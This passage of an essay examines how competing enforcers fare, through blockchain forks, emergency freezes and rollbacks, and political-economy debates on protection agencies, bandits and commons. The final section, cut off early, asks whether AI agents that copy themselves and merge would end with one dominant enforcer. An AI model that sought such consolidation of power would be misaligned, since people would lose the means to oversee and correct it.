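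A fork that copies every balance doesn't punish someone who captured the original chain by buying coins. Suppose the captor pays $20 million for a fifth of the coins on a chain worth $100 million, and 70 percent of the value then moves to a fork. If the fork copies all balances, the captor holds $6 million on the old chain and $14 million on the new one, and has lost nothing. If the fork leaves out the captor's coins, the captor keeps only the $6 million. But a majority can exclude anyone it dislikes in the same way.

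*A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) gives three well-known examples of chains that split, and they turned out quite differently.

### Ethereum and The DAO

In the spring of 2016, an investment fund on Ethereum called The DAO collected about 12 million ether, roughly 15 percent of all ether in existence. On 17 June, an attacker used a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a copy of the fund. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for about a month.

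Ethereum's developers first proposed to freeze the money with a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that is compatible with old software. They dropped the idea when researchers found that it would let anyone overload the network cheaply. They then wrote a hard fork that moved The DAO's ether to a program where investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by coin holdings, about 87 percent favoured the plan, though the votes represented less than 6 percent of all ether. Most miners installed the new software, and the fork took effect on 20 July.

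A minority thought that nobody should reverse a transaction the code had allowed. They continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether. An exchange began trading Classic's coin within days, and its price soon rose to more than a tenth of ether's. By 2025 all Classic coins together were worth less than 2 percent of all ether. The smaller chain was also cheaper to attack, and people with enough computing power rewrote parts of its history in January 2019 and three times in August 2020.

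No single body made the decision. The developers chose what to offer, but the miners and exchanges could have refused it, as the founders of Classic did. The prospect of a split didn't stop the rescue, perhaps because few people expected the old chain to survive. The split may have made Ethereum more cautious later. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a popular wallet program and locked up more than 500,000 ether that belonged to other people. The owners asked for a similar repair, but holders of most of the coins in a 2018 vote opposed it, and Ethereum never carried it out. This loss was a much smaller share of all ether than the earlier one, though, so the split may not have been the reason.

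### Steem and Hive

Steem is a blockchain that pays people for posts on a social network. At any time, 21 computer operators, called witnesses, produce its blocks, and coin holders elect 20 of them. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates with the full weight of their coins, so whoever controlled the largest share of votes could fill every elected seat. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the witnesses rarely changed and that a few large holders might control their seats.

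Steemit, the company behind the Steem blockchain, held about a fifth of the coins and had promised to spend them on development and never to vote with them. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought the company. Steem's witnesses feared that he would break the promise and froze the coins with a soft fork before he had used them.

Sun overturned the freeze on 2 March with the help of three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. They voted with their customers' coins, and Sun's candidates took all 20 seats. To vote, the exchanges had to lock up the coins for up to 13 weeks, which made it harder for customers to withdraw them. After an outcry, Binance and Huobi took back their votes, and the head of Binance said he had thought he was approving an ordinary upgrade. Users then won back some seats, but neither side had the 17 witnesses needed to change the rules.

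Sun's opponents instead left and launched a new chain, Hive, on 20 March, CoinGape reported. It began as a near copy of Steem, and users interviewed by ForkLog said its main aim was to get rid of Sun and keep the platform. Everyone received the same balance as on Steem except the company and some accounts that had supported Sun's witnesses. Binance and Huobi soon listed the new coin. Within weeks it cost more than Steem's, and at the end of 2021 more than twice as much.

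Witnesses and large holders decided to leave, but the exchanges that had helped Sun also helped the fork by listing its coin. The threat of a fork hadn't deterred Sun from buying Steemit, since no large chain had shut out its biggest holder before, but the fork did make his purchase worth less.

The people who stayed on Steem had less protection afterwards. In May 2020 its witnesses prepared a hard fork of their own to take coins worth about $7 million from accounts they called a threat to the chain, according to Cryptonewz's *Steem Drama Heats Up as Tron’s Justin Sun Threatens Vitalik Buterin*. The witnesses then carried out the fork. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes this danger, in which the members who care most about quality leave and the rest lose the people most likely to complain.

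### Bitcoin in 2017 and 2026

Bitcoin's rules limited each block to one megabyte, enough for only a few transactions a second. Some users wanted larger blocks, but others feared these would make it too expensive for ordinary people to check the chain themselves. The opponents preferred Segregated Witness, a change that rearranged the data so that more would fit. It needed support from 95 percent of mining power, and for months it had far less.

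In May 2017 more than 50 companies, including miners with over 80 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, agreed to adopt Segregated Witness and then double the block size. Some users distrusted them and announced that from 1 August their software would reject blocks from miners who didn't signal support for Segregated Witness. Miners who ignored this would risk earning coins that these users wouldn't accept. The miners signalled their support just before the deadline.

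Supporters of larger blocks left on 1 August and founded Bitcoin Cash. In November the companies that had planned to double Bitcoin's block size gave up, and their organisers admitted they didn't have enough agreement. Bitcoin Cash soon traded at about a tenth of bitcoin's price, and by 2025 at about half a percent.

In this case, the threat of a split kept companies that controlled most of the mining power from imposing a rule that many users would have refused. It is less clear how much the threat influenced miners to adopt Segregated Witness, because they had already promised in May to do so.

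Opponents of storing non-payment data in Bitcoin's blocks tried the same tactic in 2026 and failed. People had been storing images and other files there, and in October 2025 the developers of Bitcoin's main software relaxed a limit on such data. Luke Dashjr, who develops a rival version, and others supported temporary rules against such data. From 8 August 2026, the supporters' software rejected blocks that didn't signal support for these rules. Dashjr acknowledges in *Draft BIP* that nearly all miners kept mining without signalling support. He regards their blocks as invalid and accuses them of attempting a hostile fork, though they could accuse him of the same. His side has since adopted a hard fork with a different method of mining.

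The old mining method would hardly have worked with so few miners. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. If 1 percent of the computing power had stayed with the dissenters, each block would have taken almost 17 hours instead of ten minutes, and the first adjustment would have been nearly four years away. A new method also prevents Bitcoin's miners from attacking the small chain with their specialised chips, but the dissenters then start without the hardware that protects Bitcoin.

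Miners have reason to give way only if they expect many buyers of their coins to leave. That prospect was plausible enough to worry them in 2017, but evidently not in 2026.

### Stopping a theft before the money is gone

Because a fork takes weeks to organise and a theft may take only minutes, many blockchains and the programs that run on them have emergency controls. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies these controls by scope and authority. Scope is how much an intervention stops, which can be a whole network, one kind of asset, one application, one feature of an application, or single accounts. Authority is who can trigger it, which can be a few people with keys, a council with limited powers, or a community vote.

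Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency controls could have applied in 601 of them, which caused $9.6 billion in losses. Such controls were used in 130 incidents, and Elem and Talmon could verify the timing of 52 interventions. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 percent of the losses, so the value of these controls depends mostly on rare, very large thefts.

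| Who can act | Interventions | Typical time to contain the attack | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The last row makes votes look more effective than they are. Votes are good at deciding what to do with money that can no longer move, which was the situation in three of the cases. In the Ethereum case of 2016, The DAO's own rules had already trapped the money, and in two others somebody had frozen it before the vote. A fourth vote responded to a fall in the price of a dollar token, not to a theft. Elem and Talmon caution that the figure reflects recovery more than containment.

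Narrow interventions did at least as well as broad ones. Interventions aimed at one account or feature took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for those that stopped an application or network, and their average success was slightly higher.

To help designers choose, Elem and Talmon add up the expected cost of each arrangement:

standing cost + chance of attack × (time to contain × loss per minute + disruption)

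A chain loses some trust as long as somebody has the power to stop it, even if they never use it. Suppose a chain has a 10 percent chance of an attack each year, would lose $1 million a minute until it was stopped, and would suffer $5 million in disruption from the stop itself. If keyholders can stop it in 30 minutes, the expected annual loss is 0.1 × (30 + 5), or $3.5 million. If a council needs 75 minutes, the expected loss is $8 million. The keyholders are the better choice only if users' additional distrust of them costs the chain less than $4.5 million a year.

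Nobody knows how to measure that distrust. Elem and Talmon scored the tone of 271 online posts about interventions and got an average of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is too close to zero to show approval or hostility, though they read it as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions. The formula also assumes that losses keep growing until someone acts, but many thefts are over before anyone notices.

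### One flaw and five responses

In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Balancer, a currency exchange whose code runs on several blockchains. The people affected had different powers and used them differently.

| Where | Who acted | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | The team | Paused its newer pools | The pause limited the loss there, but the power to pause older pools had expired |
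| Sonic | The company behind the chain | Froze suspect accounts within two hours | The thief moved 78.5% of the funds by another route |
| StakeWise | A council of seven | Destroyed tokens in the thief's wallet and issued new ones | The council recovered $20.7 million |
| Berachain | Validators | Stopped the entire chain | The chain restarted after a trader who held the funds agreed to return them |
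| Gnosis Chain | A bridge board and validators, then the community | Froze the funds, then held a hard fork | The fork recovered $9.4 million after about a month |

The emergency switch on Balancer's older pools was designed to expire so that nobody could abuse it later, and these were the pools the thief could drain. Sonic's freeze blocked direct transfers from the suspect accounts, but the thief had signed permissions that let another account collect the money. Targeting individual accounts spares other users but is easy to get wrong. The halt at Berachain was too broad, because it also stopped people who had nothing to do with Balancer.

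StakeWise's team afterwards started a vote to give up the power it had used. This matters because emergency powers tend to last. Elem and Talmon point to Israel's state of emergency, which parliament has renewed repeatedly since 1948, and recommend requiring regular reauthorisation for emergency councils.

The clearest vote on stolen money took place on the Sui blockchain in 2025. In May a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. Validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses. Transactions on Sui, like final blocks on Ethereum, need approval from validators with two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third could block them. Recovering the money required a software change, and Cetus asked for a vote on it. The Sui Foundation abstained, and votes in favour represented 90.9 percent of the stake.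 The money then went to an account that required signatures from four of six keyholders.

### Rewinding the chain

Validators can also go back to a block before the theft and discard everything after it. In August 2026 Cronos, a blockchain that the exchange Crypto.com supports, discarded 11,000 blocks, or nearly two hours of transactions, to undo a $74 million exploit (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). Harmony announced a similar plan that month after someone forged trillions of its tokens (Faridi, 2026, *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit*).

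A rollback also cancels honest payments. Suppose Ana sold coins for $1,000 in cash during two hours that are later rolled back. She gets the coins back and keeps the cash, so the buyer loses $1,000. Companies that move assets between chains face the same problem on a larger scale, because a rollback on one chain doesn't reverse transfers on the other. When someone created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain in December 2025, its team first planned a rollback but dropped the plan after such companies and other users objected. Flow instead restricted 1,060 accounts, less than 0.01 percent of the total.

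Even Bitcoin has been rolled back. In August 2010 someone used a flaw to create 184 billion bitcoins, and miners abandoned about 50 blocks to erase them. Bitcoin was then a hobby with little trade to disrupt. In a rollback today, miners would lose far more, and so would everyone who had been paid in the meantime.

### What a freeze can't reach

North Korean hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*. Most of the money left Binance within 20 minutes. Tether and Circle did not need a vote to freeze their dollar tokens. Tether froze 971 million tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later (Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026)).

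By then the hackers had sold some of their dollar tokens for ether, which has no issuer. According to *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026), they exchanged $325 million in tokens for about $285 million in ether, a loss of 12 percent. Part of that loss came from selling so much so quickly, but it also shows roughly how much thieves will pay for an asset that no issuer can freeze. TRM Labs estimated that about $2.7 billion had been frozen in total and that the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin.

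Ether can sometimes be seized. The emergency council of Arbitrum, a separate chain linked to Ethereum, seized about $30 million in ether and its own token. Whether anyone can freeze a coin therefore depends on both the coin and the chain it is on.

### Hidden rulers or shared norms

Critics see these interventions as proof that supposedly decentralised chains have rulers who become visible only in an emergency. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks by Bybit, an exchange that had lost $1.5 billion to hackers in February 2025. Bybit found working functions for freezing funds on 16 networks and judged that another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. Together these are about a fifth of the networks scanned. VeChain objected to being listed. Its validators can block addresses, but it says they do so on the authority of a community vote held in 2019 after a theft.

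Validators can agree to halt a chain for very different reasons. Elem and Talmon class the Berachain halt, and an earlier one on BNB Chain, as actions by keyholders, although they describe validators coordinating both. If a company chooses a few dozen validators and they all respond to its message within the hour, outsiders can't easily tell whether the validators agreed with the decision or just followed instructions.

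Others read the same history as evidence that communities can enforce norms without a permanent ruler. Nobody could order Ethereum's miners to rescue The DAO, and Hive's founders shut out the largest holder on Steem even though he had won under its rules. A useful test is whether people could refuse and keep their property. The founders of Ethereum Classic did so, as did Bitcoin's miners in 2026 and the small minority that disagreed with them.

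Sui is a harder case. Its validators could have voted no, but users who objected had no second chain to stay on unless they built one. Nearly everyone also agrees that thieves should return what they took, so users can't infer from a 90.9 percent vote on that question how the same validators would treat an unpopular owner. Steem's witnesses used the same kind of tool to take coins from their opponents.

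In *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021), Vitalik Buterin argues that legitimacy, rather than code or coins, decides these contests. In his account, an outcome prevails when people accept it because they expect everyone else to accept it too. Sun bought a company and its coins but did not gain that acceptance. Ethereum Classic had nearly the same technology as Ethereum but never attracted comparable money or talent. Myerson similarly argued that constitutions work only while people expect one another to follow them.

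Buterin's idea of legitimacy becomes circular if the only way to recognise legitimacy is to see who won. He partly avoids this by listing its sources, including continuity with the past, a fair process, good results and force. But these can conflict, as in 2016, when continuity favoured Ethereum Classic and many people's sense of fairness favoured rescuing The DAO's investors. His account explains why shared expectations matter so much, but it is less useful for predicting which side they will favour.

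Some participants also have far more influence over those expectations than others. When an exchange gives one chain the old name, it tells millions of customers which coin is the real one. Circle and Tether settled much of the question in 2022, before the miners' chain existed, because users who disagreed with them would have had no dollar tokens. Steem's users could start a new chain without Sun, but they still needed Binance and Huobi to list its coin.

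## Whether competing enforcers merge into one

After a blockchain splits, both chains can carry on, because neither can stop people from using the other. Police forces and courts, however, can block each other's decisions. If two of them reach opposite verdicts about the same theft, one can send people to seize the goods and the other can send people to stop them. Polycentric enforcement, in which several independent bodies have overlapping reach, therefore needs a way to settle such clashes. Critics argue that any such method will gradually turn the many enforcers into one.

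### Why the strongest protector attracts customers

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a state who pay private agencies to protect them. When two agencies disagree about which of their clients is in the right, he saw three possible outcomes:

- One agency regularly wins the fights. The loser's clients are badly protected, so they switch to the winner.
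- Each agency wins near its own headquarters. Clients who live in the wrong area move or switch, and a border forms.
- The agencies are evenly matched and want to avoid constant fighting, so they agree to obey a common court of appeal.

In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of justice. Nozick thought this happens with protection and not with other goods because the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. A family that buys the second-best bread in town still eats well, but a family with the second-best protector loses whenever it quarrels with a client of the best one. Those losses become more frequent as more people sign up with the best protector.

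Firms that share a common court remain separate businesses. According to Libertarianism.org's essay on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the economist Murray Rothbard considered this arrangement stable and didn't call it a state, since no firm has a monopoly of force. But whoever captures the court controls the verdicts for every firm that obeys it.

### Ten thousand agencies

David Friedman, an economist who favours private law enforcement, doubts that agencies would fight often enough to produce a winner. *The Machinery of Freedom* (Friedman 1995, first published in 1973) gives the example of a stolen television. The owner's agency plans to send six men to fetch it, and the accused man's agency would have to send eight to stop them. A fight would be expensive, and both firms would have to raise their fees and could lose customers to a rival, so they let an arbitrator decide. Friedman expects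 each pair of agencies to choose an arbitrator before any dispute arises.

He takes more seriously another danger, that the agencies, which would own much of society's weaponry, could get together and make themselves a government. He thinks this might work if two or three agencies covered the United States, but if there were 10,000, the customers of any group that tried it would hire someone else to protect them. He guesses the number would be closer to 10,000, because police forces that serve more than a million people seem too large to be efficient. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found some support for this in studies of American police departments that began in the 1970s. Large departments didn't serve similar neighbourhoods better than small ones did, although size helped with specialised work such as crime laboratories.

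Friedman's argument depends on customers being able to leave easily. An agency that can stop its clients from leaving, or collect fees from people who never signed up, doesn't have to please the people who pay it. Private guards today rarely try this, but Skaperdas, an economist who studies conflict, points out that their clients can sue them or have them jailed. Without a state, clients would have to rely on other agencies to hold the guards to account. *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation* likewise argues that cooperation based on self-interest may break down when some people are physically stronger than others.

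### The network that keeps the peace

Cowen (1992), in *Law as a Public Good*, argued that the cooperation protection agencies need to settle disputes also enables them to collude. A supermarket can keep its customers during a price war with its rivals, but nobody wants a protector whose decisions other agencies ignore, so agencies need a network to settle their disputes. To survive, the network must be able to punish agencies that reject its rulings, either by force or by cutting off relations. It can then use the same sanctions against an honest newcomer, or against a member that charges less than the agreed price. Once no one can enter the market or undercut the rest, members can divide up the territory and start collecting taxes.

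Friedman replied in 1994 that outlaw agencies would lose customers even without coordinated punishment. Cowen asked in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* why market forces alone would ruin an agency that promised never to hand over its guilty clients. He also thought that having many agencies wouldn't solve the problem, because agencies too numerous to collude would also be too numerous to punish outlaws together.

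Cowen thinks the number of final arbitrators matters more than the number of police forces. The United States has about 18,000 police forces, but they all work under the courts of their states and the federal government. If small agencies colluded only with their neighbours, they would form many small governments, which he expects to merge over time.

### Arbitration and price fixing as two games

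Bryan Caplan's *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) objects that punishing outlaws and punishing competitors require different motives. A firm protects itself when it refuses to deal with a violent agency, but if it boycotts an honest agency for charging low prices, it gives up a profitable trade for the benefit of the industry.

*Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham, 2003) developed this into the claim that arbitration is self-enforcing but collusion is not. The tables below illustrate this with invented profits for two agencies, Able and Baker. Able's profit comes first in each cell.

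| Settling a dispute | Baker arbitrates | Baker fights |
|---|---|---|
| Able arbitrates | 6, 6 | 0, 2 |
| Able fights | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Fixing prices | Baker keeps the high price | Baker undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Able keeps the high price | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| Able undercuts | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

Arbitration is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does. If Baker arbitrates, Able earns 6 by arbitrating and 2 by fighting, so neither firm has to be threatened into keeping the agreement. Price fixing is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does, so both undercut and earn 6 each instead of the 8 they would earn by holding the fixed price.

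Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but they think the arbitration table makes peace look too simple. In a real dispute, each agency most wants to press its client's claim while the other backs down, and both want to avoid a fight. This leaves two stable outcomes: either Able backs down or Baker does. Neither outcome depends on who is right, and an agency that keeps backing down loses its clients. To get verdicts based on evidence, agencies must agree on arbitrators, rules, membership and a way to expel members who ignore a ruling.

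An organisation that can do all this can also forbid its members to arbitrate with a newcomer, so that the newcomer has to fight or back down in every dispute. A member might prefer to make a private deal with the newcomer, because fighting is expensive and the benefit of keeping rivals out is shared by the whole network. Cowen and Sutter give several reasons why a member might still refuse such a deal. The network could expel it or help pay for the fight, and clients might leave a member that backed down. The network could also stop hiring any arbitrator who worked for the newcomer, which is easier to check than secret discounts.

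The threat of expulsion could also sustain a price agreement. Suppose an expelled agency has to fight over every dispute and earns 1 each period. An agency that undercuts the others then gains 2 in the period when it does so and loses 7 in every later one. This works only if the others notice the discount and are willing to expel a member, and Cowen and Sutter admit that both are doubtful. They expect the network to keep out newcomers before it can control prices. A large majority could also use the threat of expulsion to change a minority's laws, for example by forcing an agency that allows drugs to ban them.

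The dispute is over whether agencies can settle their differences in pairs or depend on a single network that can shut them out. Caplan imagines about 20 agencies in Los Angeles. Covering every pair would take 190 agreements, which seems manageable. Most crime is local, so these agencies would have little business with agencies in Boston. With 10,000 agencies, the number of pairs rises to almost 50 million. If their clients often dealt with one another, the agencies would need common courts. Friedman relies on a large number of agencies to prevent a conspiracy, but that number would then also make a network more useful.

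Other industries provide evidence for both sides. Caplan points out that Visa and Mastercard are competing networks, but he concedes that antitrust law may explain why the banks within each network compete. Cowen and Sutter cite American college sports. Colleges founded the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. It later limited what colleges could give their athletes, and in 1952 it adopted penalties for colleges that exceeded the limits. Years of lawsuits, rather than competition from a rival association, forced this cartel to loosen its limits, and since 2025 colleges have been able to pay athletes directly.

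Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, therefore proposed private police and courts under a central government that handles only national defence and antitrust. He thought public opinion could keep the government within those limits. His proposal prevents agencies from colluding, but does so by putting a single enforcer above them.

### Bandits who settle and lords who compete

Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that people may be better off with one robber than with many. Suppose a village would produce 100 if nobody stole anything, and produces 100 × (1 − *t*) if it expects to lose a share *t*. Roving bandits take everything they find, because whatever they leave will go to the next gang, so the villagers produce almost nothing. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out collects

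100 × *t* × (1 − *t*)

The bandit's revenue is highest when *t* is one half. The village then produces 50, and the bandit and the villagers get 25 each. The bandit will pay for a road if it raises output by more than twice its cost, because half of the increase goes to him. But he has these incentives only while he expects to stay in power. A ruler who fears losing power next year has reason to behave like a roving bandit.

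Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) are less optimistic about rulers in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*. In their model, people can farm, rob farmers, or work for a lord who sells protection. In the simplest example, the share of output that farmers keep equals the share of their effort that they spend on guarding it. Without a lord, they spend half their effort on guarding, so they produce 0.5 units of output and keep 0.25. Professional guards are more efficient, and one guard for every four farmers stops all robbery. But a lord uses the same force to take from farmers what bandits used to take.

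The table applies their formulas to 1,000 people and assumes that each lord needs nine close aides.

| | Farmers | Guards against bandits | Soldiers against other lords | Total output | Income of each farmer | Income of each lord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lord | 500 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0.25 | – |
| One lord | 792 | 198 | 0 | 396 | 0.25 | 146 |
| Two lords | 653 | 163 | 163 | 327 | 0.25 | 39 |
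| 14 lords | 502 | 125 | 233 | 251 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

One lord makes society much more productive, but he keeps all the gain. His income attracts challengers, and each new lord needs soldiers to hold off the others. People keep becoming lords until it pays no better than farming, which in this example happens after the fourteenth lord. By then, the lords' armies and staff use up nearly all the extra output that protection from bandits made possible.

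In this model, the stable outcome is several competing lords, even though one lord would waste less. But the model doesn't let lords merge, although two lords who together earn 77 could share 146 if they did. It also assumes that an army twice as large never holds more than twice as much land. If larger armies have a bigger advantage than that, the strongest lord may be able to conquer the rest, as in Nozick's first outcome.

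One lord is not always better than none. If he can take output more easily than bandits could, farmers spend two-thirds of their effort protecting it from him and end up with 0.15 each. If his staff is large enough, total output can be lower than without a state.

Self-governing groups of farmers do best in the model as long as no lords are nearby. The groups stay small because members are tempted to leave guard duty to others, and small groups next to predatory states must spend too much defending their borders. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example of such a group surviving in the long run, but they don't rule it out. Self-governing communities can also pool their armies while keeping their own courts. The rural and urban communities of the early Swiss Confederation did this and defeated Habsburg armies in 1315 and 1386.

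### Commons whose users hire the guards

Elinor Ostrom collected cases of lasting self-government in *Governing the Commons* (1990). They included mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The local official who fined people for sending more kept half of each fine. In Valencia, farmers elected the officials who ran their canals and supervised the guards. These officials also met every week as a water court in front of the cathedral, where anyone could watch.

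Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting institutions shared:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
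- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- In larger systems, local groups belong to wider organisations.

The fourth principle applies the idea, described earlier, that a community can discipline its enforcers. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles overall. But researchers mostly study commons that already exist, so it is hard to know whether a new institution that copied them would last.

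In 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, a laboratory study of the same problem. Groups of eight could draw on a shared resource that paid everyone less when people overused it. In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse it, groups earned 21 percent of the possible gain. When players could pay to fine one another but couldn't talk, this rose to 37 percent, but only 9 percent was left after fees and fines. Groups that could talk once and chose to set up their own system of fines kept 90 percent. Other groups declined to set up fines and did worse, so the groups that chose them may have been more cooperative from the start.

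These results show that users can hire and control their own enforcers, but they are weaker evidence that such enforcers can survive without a state. Valencia's farmers held water rights from the crown, and a national government kept Japanese villages from going to war over forests. Ostrom also studied groundwater users near Los Angeles, who limited their pumping through agreements that state courts could enforce. Her seventh principle is that governments must tolerate local rules, because they can otherwise destroy them. After Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957, for example, many villagers stopped protecting trees they no longer controlled.

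### Iceland, the Hansa and Sicily

Medieval Iceland is the closest historical case to Friedman's agencies, and the encyclopedia entry *Friedman, David* on Libertarianism.org calls it arguably the best example their defenders have. From about 930, Icelanders shared laws and courts but had no king or police. Each free farmer followed one of several dozen chieftains and could switch to another. Victims had to enforce verdicts themselves, usually with a chieftain's help, and a victim too weak to do so could sell the claim to someone stronger.

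This lasted for more than 300 years. But chieftaincies were private property that people could buy and inherit, and by the early thirteenth century about six families controlled most of them. Each family ruled a continuous territory, so farmers could not easily switch chieftains. The families fought a series of civil wars, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler. Friedman replies that the death rate from these wars was roughly the same as the murder rate in the modern United States. That casts doubt on how violent the collapse was, but the chieftaincies still consolidated, and the king had encouraged this by making allies among the chieftains.

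Merchant guilds show how an organisation can go from protecting its members to excluding outsiders. Princes who robbed merchants risked a boycott, but they could weaken it by offering a few merchants special deals, so guilds threatened to expel anyone who accepted one. In 1358, the Hansa, a league of German trading towns, boycotted Flanders and threatened to exclude permanently any town or merchant that broke ranks. The city of Bruges came to terms two years later. Cowen and Sutter note that, once organised, guilds often restricted entry to benefit their members. This supports the step in Cowen's argument from punishing outlaws to excluding entrants, although the Hansa's towns never became a single state.

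The Sicilian Mafia went further towards a monopoly. The sociologist Diego Gambetta described it in 1993 as an industry that sells protection, often to people it would otherwise threaten. Its groups, called families, each held a territory. In the late 1950s, leading families set up a commission to settle disputes between them, much like Nozick's common court. The faction from Corleone gained control of the commission and killed hundreds of rivals in the early 1980s. It then ruled most of the organisation until the Italian state arrested its leader, Salvatore Riina, in 1993. The commission made this takeover easier because the faction had only one body to capture. Still, the families were secret and illegal, so their clients couldn't compare them and choose as Friedman's customers would.

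States have consolidated much more in some places than in others. The historian Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. De Jasay (2006), in *The Private Enforcement of Public Rules*, describes how medieval Europeans could take disputes to feudal lords, towns, the church or the crown, until royal courts drove out most of the competition within these states. Kings were drawn partly by the income from fines.

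But no European state conquered all the others, whereas in China the state of Qin had defeated its last rival by 221 BCE. In 2007, the political scientist William Wohlforth and his colleagues compared eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found that systems dominated by one power were about as common as balanced ones. Competing states therefore have no general tendency to merge into one or to stay in balance.

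### Guarding a single enforcer

A single enforcer, whether a king or a worldwide singleton, no longer has to fight rivals, but Hurwicz's problem of who guards the guardians remains. In *State Building in Historical Perspective*, Boix (2014) raises this as an objection to theories in which people hire a ruler by contract. Once the ruler has a monopoly of force, he has little reason to keep his side of the bargain. Citizens can restrain such a monopoly, but de Jasay argues that restraining a police force makes it much less useful.

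In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast, Hadfield's co-author, modeled how citizens could restrain a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can violate the rights of either group, and each group then decides whether to resist. If both resist, the violation fails and the ruler loses power, but if only one does, the violation succeeds and the ruler stays in power.

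Suppose each group earns 8 when the ruler respects its rights, a violation takes 3 from the victim, and resisting costs 1. The ruler attacks only group B. The table gives A's earnings first.

| | B submits | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 8, 5 | 8, 4 |
| A resists | 7, 5 | 7, 7 |

Group A earns more by staying out whatever B does. B expects this and submits, so the ruler takes from B unopposed. If the situation repeats, A may help B now so that B will help A later, because losing 1 by helping is better than losing 3 to the ruler. But the ruler can give A half of what he takes from B. A then earns 9.5 and has no reason to help B as long as it trusts the ruler to go on sharing. Weingast found that either arrangement can be stable, so a ruler may respect everyone's rights or rob one group with the other's support.

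The groups must agree on what counts as a violation before they can resist together. If A considers a new tax lawful and B considers it theft, B will resist alone and lose. Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers, described earlier, had the same problem with a dishonest seller. Weingast thought a constitution or a pact between rival leaders could solve this problem by stating in advance which acts people should resist.

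His main example is England after 1688. James II had alienated both main parties, the Whigs and the Tories, and they joined to replace him. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed things a monarch could not do, such as raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about much else, but each could now recognise a violation and expect the other to recognise it too. A written list doesn't help if one group is willing to let the ruler break it at the other's expense, and many countries with good constitutions have had rulers who ignored them.

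### When consolidation stops short of monopoly

Nozick's argument applies to enforcers who must impose one final verdict by force. Evaluators don't have to fight or share a court when they disagree. A seller can have a good rating on one site and a bad one on another, and two credit rating agencies can disagree about a bond for years. Network effects can still concentrate the market for evaluations, as they do for online marketplaces.

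Where enforcers do use force, several can survive if conquest becomes harder as the conqueror grows. Distance and mountains can have this effect, and so can alliances among the states it might attack next. Europe's major powers repeatedly joined forces against whichever of them seemed about to dominate the rest. The states that Qin defeated also formed alliances, but Qin broke them up.

Peaceful enforcers are less likely to become a cartel when most disputes are local, the two enforcers involved can settle them directly, and clients can leave easily. Iceland's farmers could no longer leave easily once the leading families controlled whole regions. If enforcers need a common court, they can limit its power by separating the choice of judges from decisions about who may join. That way, a member expelled for charging low prices could still get a fair hearing.

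Clients also have to treat the exclusion of an honest newcomer as a violation and be ready to leave agencies that take part in it. This is Weingast's condition applied to a network of agencies instead of a ruler. It is hard to meet because the agencies will describe the newcomer as an outlaw. Clients need a way to tell honest newcomers from real outlaws, such as public hearings and published reasons for every expulsion.

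## Enforcement among AI agents

Clients of protection agencies see little of what those agencies do. AI agents might see much more, since they could read one another's records or even the computations behind a promise. But they can also copy themselves, merge, and perhaps outgrow their rivals within months, so it is unclear whether they would keep many enforcers or end up with one.

### Whether competition preserves what people value

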